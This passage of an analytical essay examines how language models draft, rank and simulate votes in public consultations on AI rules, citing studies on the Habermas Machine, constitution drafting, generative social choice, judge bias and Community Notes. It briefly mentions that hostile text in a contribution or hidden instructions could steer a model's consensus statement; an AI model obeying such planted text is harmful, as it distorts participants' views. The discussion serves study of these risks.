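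Technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a similar concern in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, asking whether people would judge identical statements differently if they believed a human had written them. Researchers could easily test this by giving different groups the same text under different labels. An AI label did not significantly change the effect of Vuk and colleagues' ArgumentBot, but considering an argument is a smaller step than accepting a whole statement as your group's view.

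### Agreement without a conversation

Some critics also doubt that using the machine counts as deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overvalues agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. A language model even wrote the questions, based on human examples, and the researchers then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. In the 0–10 example, this is like choosing the scale before anybody proposes a number.

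On the value of agreement, Tessler and colleagues reasonably reply that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared opinion. The machine could write a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and participants could then vote on Y or negotiate over it. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise and reject, not as binding policy. Reporting disagreements this way would suit a value-setting process, since a developer needs to know which questions are still open. However, the system they tested learned to maximise endorsement, and people may be less likely to endorse a frank account of a disagreement than a pleasant statement that hides it.

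Palomo Hernández also points out that Google benefits if its AI appears to heal political divisions, because people who see less risk in AI may demand less regulation. This argument doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it is much stronger if the consultation is about AI itself, because a company would then be supplying the system that drafts rules for its own products. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system.

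Sætra mainly objects that participants never meet. He sees deliberation as a social process that builds trust and empathy, often through friction, and the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect each other more. He thinks the AI may produce wording without dealing with the underlying tensions.

Tessler and colleagues cite Sætra and accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing from their process. They reply that working alone protects people from social pressure, that these qualities matter more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on a document, and that a face-to-face meeting excludes almost everyone the decision affects. In surveys after the sessions, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome and very few felt pushed towards a view. But the experiments on writing assistants and facilitators showed that people are poor judges of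 that.

The reply is fair for a written set of AI rules, since the participants don't have to live together afterwards. But conversation also limits the drafter's power. In the Romer and Rosenthal example, the result returns to 4 because somebody can propose 5 and others can support it. People who send their critiques separately to a machine can't organise around a different text, and may never learn that most of the group wanted one.

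### Drafting between rounds of discussion

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's working paper *Beyond Moderation* describes an experiment with a design called Dynamic Deliberation, in which people discuss a political issue online in several rounds. Between rounds, a model writes consensus statements for them to vote on and proposes topics that would refine or extend emerging areas of agreement. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the discussion and its outcome. These effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

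Participants talk to one another, so they can tell the group what is wrong with a statement before the next one arrives. But the model also influences the group by choosing the topic. Suppose a group agrees that chatbots should say they aren't human but is split over whether they may act as romantic partners. A model looking for emerging agreement would probably suggest discussing how to word the disclosure. After a few such rounds, the group would have a polished rule about disclosure and none about romance, even though it never decided to drop that subject. Organisers could keep most of the design and let participants vote on the next topic.

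### Writing AI principles from people's reasons

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) have a model draft the rules for AI directly. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, builds on Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a model generates principles that could explain why people preferred one of two chatbot answers.

Guessing people's reasons from their choices is unreliable. In one example from Bell and colleagues, a user wrote the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and the person comparing two replies preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one seemed dismissive. A model given only that choice might infer that people want more detail. The researchers therefore use the reasons people wrote down, along with general statements from a survey about how AI should behave.

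A model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more principles. Software then groups similar principles, and the model summarises the five closest to the centre of each group. The method scores principles that came from reasons by how well they predict people's choices between answers. It scores those that came from general statements by how tightly their group clusters, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution contained the five highest-scoring principles of each kind.

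Even the first step can change what someone said. One person in the survey asked AI to remember past conversations and learn "what I like and don't like". The model turned this into the principle that AI should remember past conversations and learn user preferences. She was asking about her own chats, but the principle covers everyone, including people who would rather a chatbot forgot them. Bell and colleagues make principles general on purpose, because most reasons are too specific to use as rules. But the main thing a consultation has to decide is often whether a personal wish should become a rule for everyone.

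Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare the new constitution with one from the older method. Forty-one preferred the new one for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the preference disappeared. The largest gap was in fairness, where the older method's principles scored 4.33 out of 5 and the new method's scored 4.08. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. If that is right, people who vote on principles separately, as the participants in Anthropic's 2023 consultation did, may approve a set they wouldn't have chosen as a whole.

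The survey is better evidence for using people's stated values than for having a model write them up. Models wrote both constitutions, and only the new method drew on the general survey, in which people mentioned safety and fairness far more often. It would have been more useful to include a version that people drafted from the same material.

The text did affect the models trained on it. Bell and colleagues trained one small model on each constitution and gave both 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' own coding, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other. Small drafting choices could therefore make a considerable difference to how a model later behaves.

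Bell and colleagues say that their method produces only candidates, and that its scores don't count as public support because the people whose reasons it uses never saw the principles. They say developers should have the people affected discuss and ratify a constitution before using it. Ratification is necessary, but a single vote on ten finished principles would closely resemble the take-it-or-leave-it budget.

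### One draft, several drafts or participants' own

We can compare the main ways of dividing up the work using the 0–10 example. The voters still want 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, the existing rule is still 0, and the model leans towards 7. If there is more than one draft, the winner is the one that beats each of the others in a majority vote.

| Who drafts | Drafts on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes one | 7 | 7 |
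| Model writes three | 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| Participants write, model edits each upwards by 0.4 | 1.4, 3.4, 4.4, 6.4, 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Participants write and amend | Any | 4 |

Offering several drafts helps only if they differ in substance. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may feel badly represented by the available statements even if the vote is fair. In the 2024 experiments, the machine avoided exact duplicates, but nothing ensured that the statements covered the range of opinion in the group. Three versions of the same idea can give people a sense of choice while leaving the model's influence almost intact. An organiser could ask for one draft from each side of the main disagreement, or use different models, although models often share leanings.

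When participants write the drafts, voters can undo some of the model's bias by choosing a different draft. If the model moved every text up by one point, the draft from the participant who wanted 3 would move to 4 and win. The model's influence is limited to the size of its edits, which anyone can measure by comparing the texts before and after.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, let participants in gun-control chats accept, change or ignore each suggested rewording. Drafting rules is a harder test of this control, because a word like "should" or "must" matters more in a rule than in a chat, and because most people in Röttger and colleagues' study accepted the model's version without changes. A value-setting process could mark each edit, keep the original wording unless the author approves the change, and show voters both versions.

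Leaving the drafting to participants has drawbacks. Many people don't want to write a rule, confident writers will submit more drafts than others, and a thousand drafts are too many for anyone to read. Someone then has to shorten the list, which brings back the problems of grouping and summarising. Human drafters also have their own leanings, though these at least differ from group to group. Outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the Habermas Machine's to express the writer's opinion.

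Hostile text in a contribution can also bias the consensus statement a model writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines this risk. If a model writes the drafts, participants need at least the right to put a rival text on the ballot. Few would have to use it, because on the 0–10 scale one person proposing 4 is enough to defeat the draft at 7.

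## Ranking and choosing between drafts

A ballot has room for only a few drafts, so somebody has to choose which ones to include. A model that makes this choice is judging, and it can do this in three ways. It can use what each participant has written to predict how that person would rank the drafts. It can score the drafts against criteria such as clarity or balance. Or it can replace the participants with simulated people who discuss the drafts and vote.

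Real votes can show whether a prediction was right. A score for "balance" is harder to test, because votes don't measure how balanced a text is. If a simulation fully replaces the participants, there are no real votes to reveal its mistakes.

### The election inside the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine runs a simulated vote on its drafts before the participants see any of them. One model writes perhaps 32 candidate statements for a group of five. A second model, the reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate, making 160 predictions in all. The machine turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking, counts the rankings as votes, and shows the group the winner or the top few.

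It counts the votes with the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method disregards the narrowest of the three majorities.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting method in which near-copies don't split the vote. Suppose three people want a strict rule and two want a loose one, and the machine has drafted three wordings of the strict rule. If each supporter of the strict rule has a different favourite wording, a count of first choices gives the loose rule two votes and each strict wording one, so the loose rule wins. Under the Schulze method, every strict wording beats the loose rule by three to two. This matters when one model writes 32 drafts, many of them probably similar.

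Anyone with the rankings can repeat the count, but the rankings are a reward model's guesses. Tessler and colleagues accept that the election is fair only if the model is about equally accurate for everyone. They warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. They suggest, among other things, that the system could ask a participant a clarifying question when its prediction of her preference is uncertain.

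A single wrong prediction can change the winner. Take the five voters from the chatbot reminder example, who want 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A draft at 4 beats a draft at 6 by three votes to two. But suppose the person who wants 4 writes so tentatively that the reward model predicts she wants 5.5. The draft at 6 then wins the predicted election. If the group sees only that draft, it will pass, because she and the voters who want 6 and 9 all prefer it to the existing rule at 0.

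### Drafts that nobody sees

She has no reason to complain afterwards, because she doesn't know that the machine wrote a draft at 4 and discarded it. When a human chair drops a motion, the person who proposed it usually notices, whereas nobody in the room wrote the machine's discarded draft. She can criticise the draft at 6, but she can't ask for the draft at 4 to be restored.

Publishing all the drafts with their predicted rankings would let outsiders look for a pattern in what the AI discards, but few participants would read them. A more practical option, which Tessler and colleagues propose, would be to tell each participant something like "we think you prefer this draft to that one" and let them correct the prediction.

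*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) aims for a selection process that people can audit. It describes a simulator for deliberative polls that stores enough information to reconstruct every set of arguments it served. Each selection is therefore traceable, but the method behind it can still be crude. The simulated participants use TF-IDF to choose which existing texts represent their views. TF-IDF compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. By that measure, "a chatbot may remember its users" and "a chatbot may never remember its users" are very similar, even though they contradict each other.

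### Generative social choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) try to prove a property of the selection itself. Their process produces a slate of statements that can contradict one another, and matches each to an equal share of the participants. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The process guarantees "balanced justified representation". Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement on the slate that represents person $i$. The guarantee rules out any group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people (here 20), together with any statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$, for which

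$$u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta \quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

In other words, if 20 people would all rate some statement "excellent" or better, the slate must give at least one of them a statement they rate that highly. The other 19 may get statements they rate lower, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. But unlike any ordinary vote, it covers every statement that anyone could write, including those nobody has written.

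The process finds the statement and the 20 people for which the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible. It puts that statement on the slate, removes those people, and repeats. This leaves no group of 20 neglected. If 20 people all rate some statement at $\theta$ or higher, then all of them and that statement were still available when the process first removed one of them. The process chose a statement that did at least as well for its own 20 people, so the removed member must also rate the chosen statement at $\theta$ or higher.

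This proof assumes that a model answers two kinds of query perfectly: how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and which of all possible statements would best suit some 20 of the remaining people.

Fish and colleagues tested the rating predictions with a survey of 100 Americans about abortion. Each participant wrote about their views and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then predicted each rating from the person's text and their other four ratings. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

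The process then wrote a slate of five statements, which a new sample of 100 people rated. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 people said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But the researchers used these ratings to choose the matches, picking those that gave the highest average. When GPT-4o wrote a slate in response to a single request, with no guarantee, 78 people rated their statement that highly. The experiment gives good evidence that five varied statements can cover most American opinion on abortion, where the main positions are familiar, but much less evidence that the guarantee improved the result.

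Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. Let $\beta$ be the largest error in a predicted rating, and $\delta$ the number of rating points by which the drafting can fall short. A neglected group may then have no claim unless its members rate their own statements more than

$$2\beta+\delta$$

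points below $\theta$. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. If both errors are one point, the gap is three points, which is the difference between "well" and "exceptionally" on the scale in the abortion survey. The average error in that survey was already 0.93, and $\beta$ is the largest error. The group may also need more than 20 members if the drafted statements attract fewer supporters than the best possible ones would. In their simulations, the process did much better than this worst case.

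Boehmer and colleagues also tested the method on drug reviews and on comments from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the original writers to rate the slates, so they had GPT-4o estimate the ratings. The process had already used GPT-4o to choose the statements, and scoring it with the same predictions would have given it an unfair advantage, so they wrote a separate, more expensive set of instructions for the evaluation. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, although they came from the same model and concerned the same people. The low correlation helps keep the evaluation independent, but also means that at least one set must often be wrong.

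For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a vote in which participants' own statements appear alongside the slate. The organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement showed that the slate had neglected a large enough group. The result would be no worse than choosing among participants' statements, even if the model's answers were badly wrong. This safeguard relies on the vote instead of the proof, and works only if people read and rate enough of the statements.

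### A small bias and many drafts

Choosing from a large number of drafts can turn a slight bias into a substantial one. Suppose, for illustration, that a drafting model has no political bias, so its drafts lean left as often as right. The judge scores them mainly on quality, but its scores have a correlation of 0.2 with how far left a draft leans. Political leaning then accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores, which most people would consider negligible.

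If the leanings and scores follow normal distributions, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts shifts the expected leaning of the winner by

$$0.2\times E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)]$$

standard deviations, where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

| Drafts to choose from | Expected maximum | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
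| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 |

With 16 drafts, about 64% of the winners lean left, compared with 50% of all drafts. Sixteen is a realistic number. Fish and colleagues report that the 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine chose the best of 16 drafts, and Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example for the current design. No single winner would look suspicious, because the unbiased drafter could have written any of them, so the pattern would be visible only across many groups.

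Part of such a correlation may be legitimate, because if the participants themselves prefer left-leaning drafts on some question, an accurate judge will rank those drafts higher too. Steering is the part of the correlation that doesn't appear in the participants' real votes. The size of the shift also depends on how much the drafts differ. When all 16 are nearly the same, even a strongly biased judge can't change the final text much.

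### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge may also favour text it wrote. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers to a standard set of difficult requests with other models' ratings of the same answers. Some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, while others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and all of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o only slightly.

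Models may also favour output from related models. In nine of 12 pairings, judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models showed a preference for the related model's output. Coin flips would produce nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Still, an organiser who wants an independent judge shouldn't assume that a model is independent because it has a different product name.

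A model that rates its own answers highly may simply write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the real quality of an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead removes writing style from the test by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. Each model still had a recognisable pattern of choices, but the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made them. When the researchers added labels, judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's, even if the label was false.

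That is encouraging, because it suggests that models don't favour their own choices once style and labels are gone. Organisers can easily remove labels from drafts, but not style, since a draft rule is a piece of prose. If a participant's rough draft competes with a model's polished one, a judge that favours familiar prose will tend to discard the participant's, whatever the two drafts propose.

When the same model drafts and judges, its political leaning also affects the result twice. Suppose the drafts now lean left by 0.3 standard deviations on average. A judge with the same leaning, choosing the best of 16, adds another 0.35, so the winner leans left by 0.65. If the judge leaned equally far to the right, the winner would instead lean right by 0.05. Organisers can't count on finding two models whose biases nearly cancel, but a single model used for both tasks can't offset its own bias.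 The problem would grow if a developer then trained the drafting model on the judge's choices, because each round would start from drafts that already leaned further left.

### When a model's choice is worth having

The best reason to use a model as a judge is that people don't have time to read hundreds of drafts. Even thirty-two of the Habermas Machine's statements come to about 4,000 words. Reading those would take about 17 minutes at a normal speed, which is longer than the whole procedure took for one question. If participants had to read every candidate, the machine could write only a few, which would remove most of the benefit of selecting among them.

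Another advantage of the model's predictions is that they are usually easier to check than a human committee's shortlist. An organiser could put the predicted winner on the ballot with a few randomly chosen discarded drafts, all unlabelled. If the model predicts that 80% of participants will prefer its winner to a random discarded draft and only 60% do, the model is overconfident. If the figure is 65% for native speakers and 50% for everyone else, the winner has no advantage with the second group, and the model may be misinterpreting what they wrote.

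The winning draft needs its own check because its predicted score is usually too high. Each predicted score combines how much people like a draft with some error, and the highest of 32 scores is probably high partly by luck. If real differences and errors vary equally, error accounts for half of the winner's apparent lead on average. A model that predicts well for typical drafts could therefore still overestimate how much people like the one it chooses.

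In a large consultation, people can often choose between drafts themselves. If 1,000 participants each read four drafts chosen at random from 32, every draft gets about 125 readers, and the organiser can compare average ratings without predicting anyone's opinion. Five people reading four drafts each produce only 20 readings for the same 32 drafts. The argument from reading time is therefore strongest for small groups and much weaker for a national consultation that needs a single text.

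### Replacing participants with simulated ones

Simulation goes further by removing the need for people to vote. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* uses data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 election to explore personal "digital twins", which are models trained to act as intermediaries or assistants for individual voters. A person could correct a twin that represented her badly, but only if she saw what it did.

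Gudiño-Rosero describes a loop in which every participant is a model. A mediator drafts several statements, simulated lawmakers rate how well each one represents them, and the statement with the highest average rating wins. Their feedback then goes into the next round of drafts. The lawmakers never see one another's views directly, and their positions stay fixed, so they can't persuade each other. Averaging can also select a statement that completely fails one lawmaker. If four lawmakers rate one statement 6, 6, 6 and 0 and another 4 each, the first wins with an average of 4.5.

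The most ambitious version is Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), which suggests using language models to simulate public deliberation at scale. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, presents it as a personal idea for discussion and describes it as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an older term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. AI systems already face questions of value, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Leike expects them to face much harder ones, such as which scientific research to pursue or which drugs are safe enough to approve.

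No citizens' assembly could meet often enough to answer every such question, and a few employees now answer many of them. A simulation that reliably reproduced what an assembly would decide could be a considerable improvement. However, Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions.

So far, simulations have not been reliable enough. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared them with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

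| | At the start | After the briefing material | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Lowest of six simulations | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Highest of six simulations | 89.0 | 63.3 | 49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's choice. In four of the six, agents that reasoned alone ended up closer to the real panel than agents that debated. This is only one poll in one country, and newer models may do better. But these agents had real people's survey answers, which a simulation of public opinion on a new question would lack.

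If a developer wanted to use simulations anyway, it could put one question in 20, chosen at random, to a real assembly and publish how often the simulation and the assembly agreed. Without checks like this, a simulated public is the extreme case of circularity, because models supply both the opinions and the text that later models learn from. Simulated participants are more useful for testing a consultation before it opens. *Rules Before Oracles* uses them this way because researchers can't ask a human electorate to repeat the same poll under dozens of settings. If a mistake in testing leads to a poor design, real participants can still expose it.

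### Scoring the quality of a discussion

Models can also judge how well people discussed something without choosing what they decide. Li and colleagues used a model to score discussions on the Discourse Quality Index. A low score might lead an organiser to change the format or retrain a moderator, but it doesn't change the text, so errors do less harm.

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) tested how closely models agree with human coders. Four models and two people scored 200 contributions to UK House of Commons debates on public safety. They rated how well speakers justified their positions, whether they showed respect for social groups, and whether they engaged with counterarguments. Each model scored every contribution five times, and Liu combined the scores by taking medians.

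Liu measured agreement with a statistic called AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders agree perfectly:

| | The two people | Models and lead coder |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Liu concludes that the models could code justification and respect without a human, but not counterarguments. The conclusion about counterarguments is clearly right. One person gave the top score to 47.5% of the contributions and the other to 1%, so the instructions were too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

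The conclusion about justification and respect is less secure because most contributions received the same middle score. If two coders ignored the text and each independently gave a random 90% of contributions one score and the rest another, they would agree 82% of the time. Their AC1 would be 0.78, but their Cohen's kappa would be 0. Liu had planned to use kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when one score dominates. In the thesis, kappa between the models and the lead coder was only 0.10 for justification and 0.23 for respect. Even allowing for kappa's flaw, the high AC1 values don't show that models can tell a good argument from a mediocre one. The two people's kappa was similarly low, so a better test would need more varied contributions as well as clearer instructions.

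Politicians in Parliament also speak differently from members of the public, and Liu acknowledges that the instructions would need separate testing in citizens' discussions. The part of the index Liu used gives no credit for personal stories, so a participant who describes what happened to her father may score lower than one who lists three premises. That does limited harm if the organiser only uses the score to compare two formats. If the organiser uses the score to decide whose contributions count for more, or which group's draft goes forward, the model is again choosing the text.

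## What is gained and lost by restricting the model's role

An organiser can set three main limits on the model's role. The strictest allows the model only to facilitate, by translating, asking questions and managing turns. A middle limit also lets it draft, but only people choose between the drafts. The loosest lets it both draft and judge, as the Habermas Machine does when it writes many statements and picks which ones a group will see. Summarising counts as drafting here because a summary often becomes the text that people work from.

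### Reasons to keep models out of decisions

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) assess models in four roles: summarising, aggregating opinions, standing in for individual voters, and facilitating. They conclude that models should stay "well clear" of formal democratic decisions, but think models could help in the informal public debate around those decisions.

Much of their case concerns the people who lose. Someone who loses a majority vote can count the hands and see why, but when a model interprets everybody's views and writes a consensus statement, the losers can't repeat the calculation, and a second run might have produced a different statement. They also can't rule out that somebody steered the model with hidden instructions. This gives people who already dislike the result a good reason not to accept it.

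Lazar and Manuali also doubt that drafting by models solves a real problem, because democratic politics is rarely short of proposals. In their view, a statement that everyone endorses may just be vague, and participants in experiments have little at stake. They object to simulated voters because a model that predicts what you would say can't be changed by meeting someone who disagrees with you. They value that kind of change for its own sake.

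The argument about losing is much stronger against judging than against drafting. If people vote on a model's drafts and the organiser publishes the votes, the losers can still check the result by counting them. They can't tell why those drafts were on the ballot rather than others, but they could make the same complaint about a human committee. So this part of the argument supports the middle limit about as well as the strict one.

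Lazar and Manuali also concede that equal standing and public authorisation matter much more when the state uses its coercive power than when people discuss "conversational norms for chatbots". That seems right for a rule about tone, but a rule about when an AI agent may spend a user's money or report a user to the police is closer to a law.

Enríquez and colleagues also hold that models should stay at "arm's length" from formal decisions, and argue that this restriction gives up little. Deliberative polls seldom involve more than a few hundred people, and citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Models could extend deliberation to many more people by prompting reflection, grouping and summarising opinions, and moderating. Each extra participant would then require some computing instead of staff time. Enríquez and colleagues stress that none of this requires a model to reach conclusions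 for anyone.

This is an argument about costs, not an experimental result, and it depends on the model summarising what people say. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that model-written summaries often omit minority views. Leaving an objection out of a summary is in effect a decision about it, even if nobody asked the model to make one. An organiser who followed their plan would need the middle limit and a way for people to correct the summaries.

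### Strengthening or replacing people's abilities

Chwalisz and colleagues at DemocracyNext would limit AI's role differently. They see a citizens' assembly as a place to practise deliberation as well as a way to produce recommendations. They divide this practice into seven "muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

Their test for a tool comes from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if the ability remains when someone takes the tool away, as arithmetic does after practice with an abacus. If the ability fades, the tool is competitive. The results don't match a rule that permits only facilitation:

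| Use of the model | Allowed under facilitation only? | DemocracyNext's view |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and captioning | Yes | Strengthens |
| Asking participants about their own values | Yes | Strengthens |
| Deciding who speaks and for how long | Yes | Replaces |
| Pointing out an objection the group has ignored | No | Strengthens |
| Writing a first summary for the group to revise | No | Strengthens |
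| Writing a consensus statement | No | Replaces |

Chwalisz and colleagues object to AI moderators that enforce rigid speaking times regardless of context, emotion or how a person talks. This criticism seems to apply to Stanford's automated moderator, with its 45-second turns. Running a discussion is also one of the seven abilities, and nobody practises it if software takes over. Chwalisz and colleagues would rather have a model send private hints to an inexperienced human facilitator. They also approve of a model that raises a neglected objection, which is close to what Vuk and colleagues' ArgumentBot did by suggesting missing arguments.

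The two approaches conflict because they guard against different harms. A role restriction limits how far a model can change the text, while DemocracyNext's test concerns what people can still do without the model. A developer that consults the public once mainly needs a text that reflects what people think, so limiting the model's changes should usually take priority. People's ability to work without the model matters more if the developer consults the same public every time it revises its rules. People who had always started from a model's draft might eventually struggle to write one without it, and the middle limit would then be hard to tighten.

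Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that DemocracyNext's evidence is thin. No one has tested what happens when most of these tools are taken away, so the table records reasoned guesses. Chwalisz and colleagues also allow for exceptions. A calculator may weaken mental arithmetic while making harder mathematics possible, and a summarising tool could likewise leave people more time to argue about what matters.

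### What a strict limit gives up

Supporters of drafting can cite the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, in which the Habermas Machine raised agreement by about eight points while live facilitators didn't increase it. But Tessler and colleagues credit the machine's judging with most of the support that its statements received, so we can't tell from this result how much of that gain would remain if the machine only drafted and people did the judging.

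A rough calculation suggests that the middle limit could keep much of the benefit of selection. Suppose drafts vary in how well a group would like them, and follow a normal distribution. If the group reads four random drafts and correctly picks its favourite, that draft will on average be 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical one. A model that picks the best of 32 by prediction gains

$$2.07\times r$$

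where $r$ is the correlation between its predictions and the group's real opinion. At $r=0.5$ the two methods are about equal. At $r=0.7$ the model does better, with 1.45 against 1.03. Reading four statements of the machine's usual length takes about two minutes, which seems a fair price for leaving the choice to people.

Another objection is that if models are kept out, their work goes to people who are also biased. Lazar and Manuali accept that the officials who summarise consultations are biased, but they hold models to a higher standard because an official can answer for a mistake and the biases of many officials tend to cancel out. The point about biases cancelling out holds for a ministry with hundreds of analysts, but not for a single consultation in which three people edit the final text.

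*Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation of that kind. At the University of Turku in Finland, 470 students met online in April 2026 to discuss how students should be allowed to use AI. They were divided into 86 small groups, and each group wrote three recommendations. The organisers condensed the 258 recommendations into six key messages. They also gave the university all 258 in their original form so that staff can check the summary, but a busy administrator will probably read only the six key messages.

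When the subject is AI, human editors have one advantage over a model. Their leanings may be as strong, but those leanings don't come from the model that the new rules are supposed to govern, so they don't add to the loop described at the start. The editors lose this advantage if they paste the recommendations into a chatbot.

### How many people a consultation can reach

Supporters of AI also argue that strict limits would keep consultations small. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) writes that AI makes structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. One of his examples is Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. The example shows wide participation, but it is weak evidence for dialogue on that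 scale because people who send comments to a city are not talking to each other.

Weinberg supports the middle limit only with checks. He wants organisers to return AI summaries to participants for correction before any decision-maker sees them, and he would bar any tool that loses more dissenting and uncommon views than human analysts do. He thinks most public bodies lack the staff to choose or audit these tools, and no certification standard exists to help them.

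The Turku consultation gives a rough idea of what a strict limit would cost. Its 470 participants met in two-hour sessions, each with a human facilitator, for a total of about 172 facilitator hours. At the same group size, 10,000 people would need 1,830 groups and 3,660 hours. At an assumed €40 an hour, facilitation would cost about €146,000. The Turku students received €80 each, which would come to €800,000 for 10,000 people. Free automated facilitation would therefore save about 15% of the combined cost. The estimate leaves out training and preparation, but paying participants appears to be the larger expense.

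Those 10,000 people would write about 5,500 recommendations, which one person could read in about 180 hours at two minutes each. Sorting and merging them consistently would take several times longer, but a small team could do it in a few months. With a million people, facilitation alone would take 366,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full-time for a year. A strict limit is therefore practical for a consultation of 10,000 people, which is several times larger than the forums companies have held about AI so far. It becomes a serious obstacle if a developer wants to consult millions of people, or tens of thousands every month.

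### Community Notes: models write, people rate

The largest test of the middle limit comes from fact-checking. Community Notes lets users of the social network X add short notes that give context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The scoring formula is public. It treats user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as a sum:

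$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ reflects how generously the user rates, and $f_u f_n$ is high when the note suits the user's political outlook. The term $i_n$ measures how helpful the note is across outlooks, and X shows the note only if $i_n$ is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters have $f_u=1$, 20 have $f_u=-1$, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone. The 80 all rate one note 1 and the 20 all rate it 0, while everyone rates a second note 0.8. Both notes average 0.8, but $i_n$ is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Anyone can repeat this calculation, which addresses much of Lazar and Manuali's complaint about opaque decisions.

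Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes rated helpful each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026, after X let AI systems propose notes in September 2025. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the largest AI writer. In June 2026, their AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of users' ratings. Its notes needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as all other notes did.

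Some outside evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues cite Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer and found that its notes beat the human average after they adjusted for how many people had rated each note. Mantzarlis separately found that a larger share of AI-written notes than of human-written ones earned the helpful label.

The AI notes, which Miller and colleagues describe as an addition, may also have replaced some human notes. If helpful notes rose from 100 to 186 a day and the AI writer's share was still 52%, it would have written 97 of them and everyone else, including other AI writers, 89. The number from humans would then have dropped by more than a tenth. This calculation applies a June share to a September total, and people could have written fewer notes for other reasons. Either way, X's users got many more helpful notes than before.

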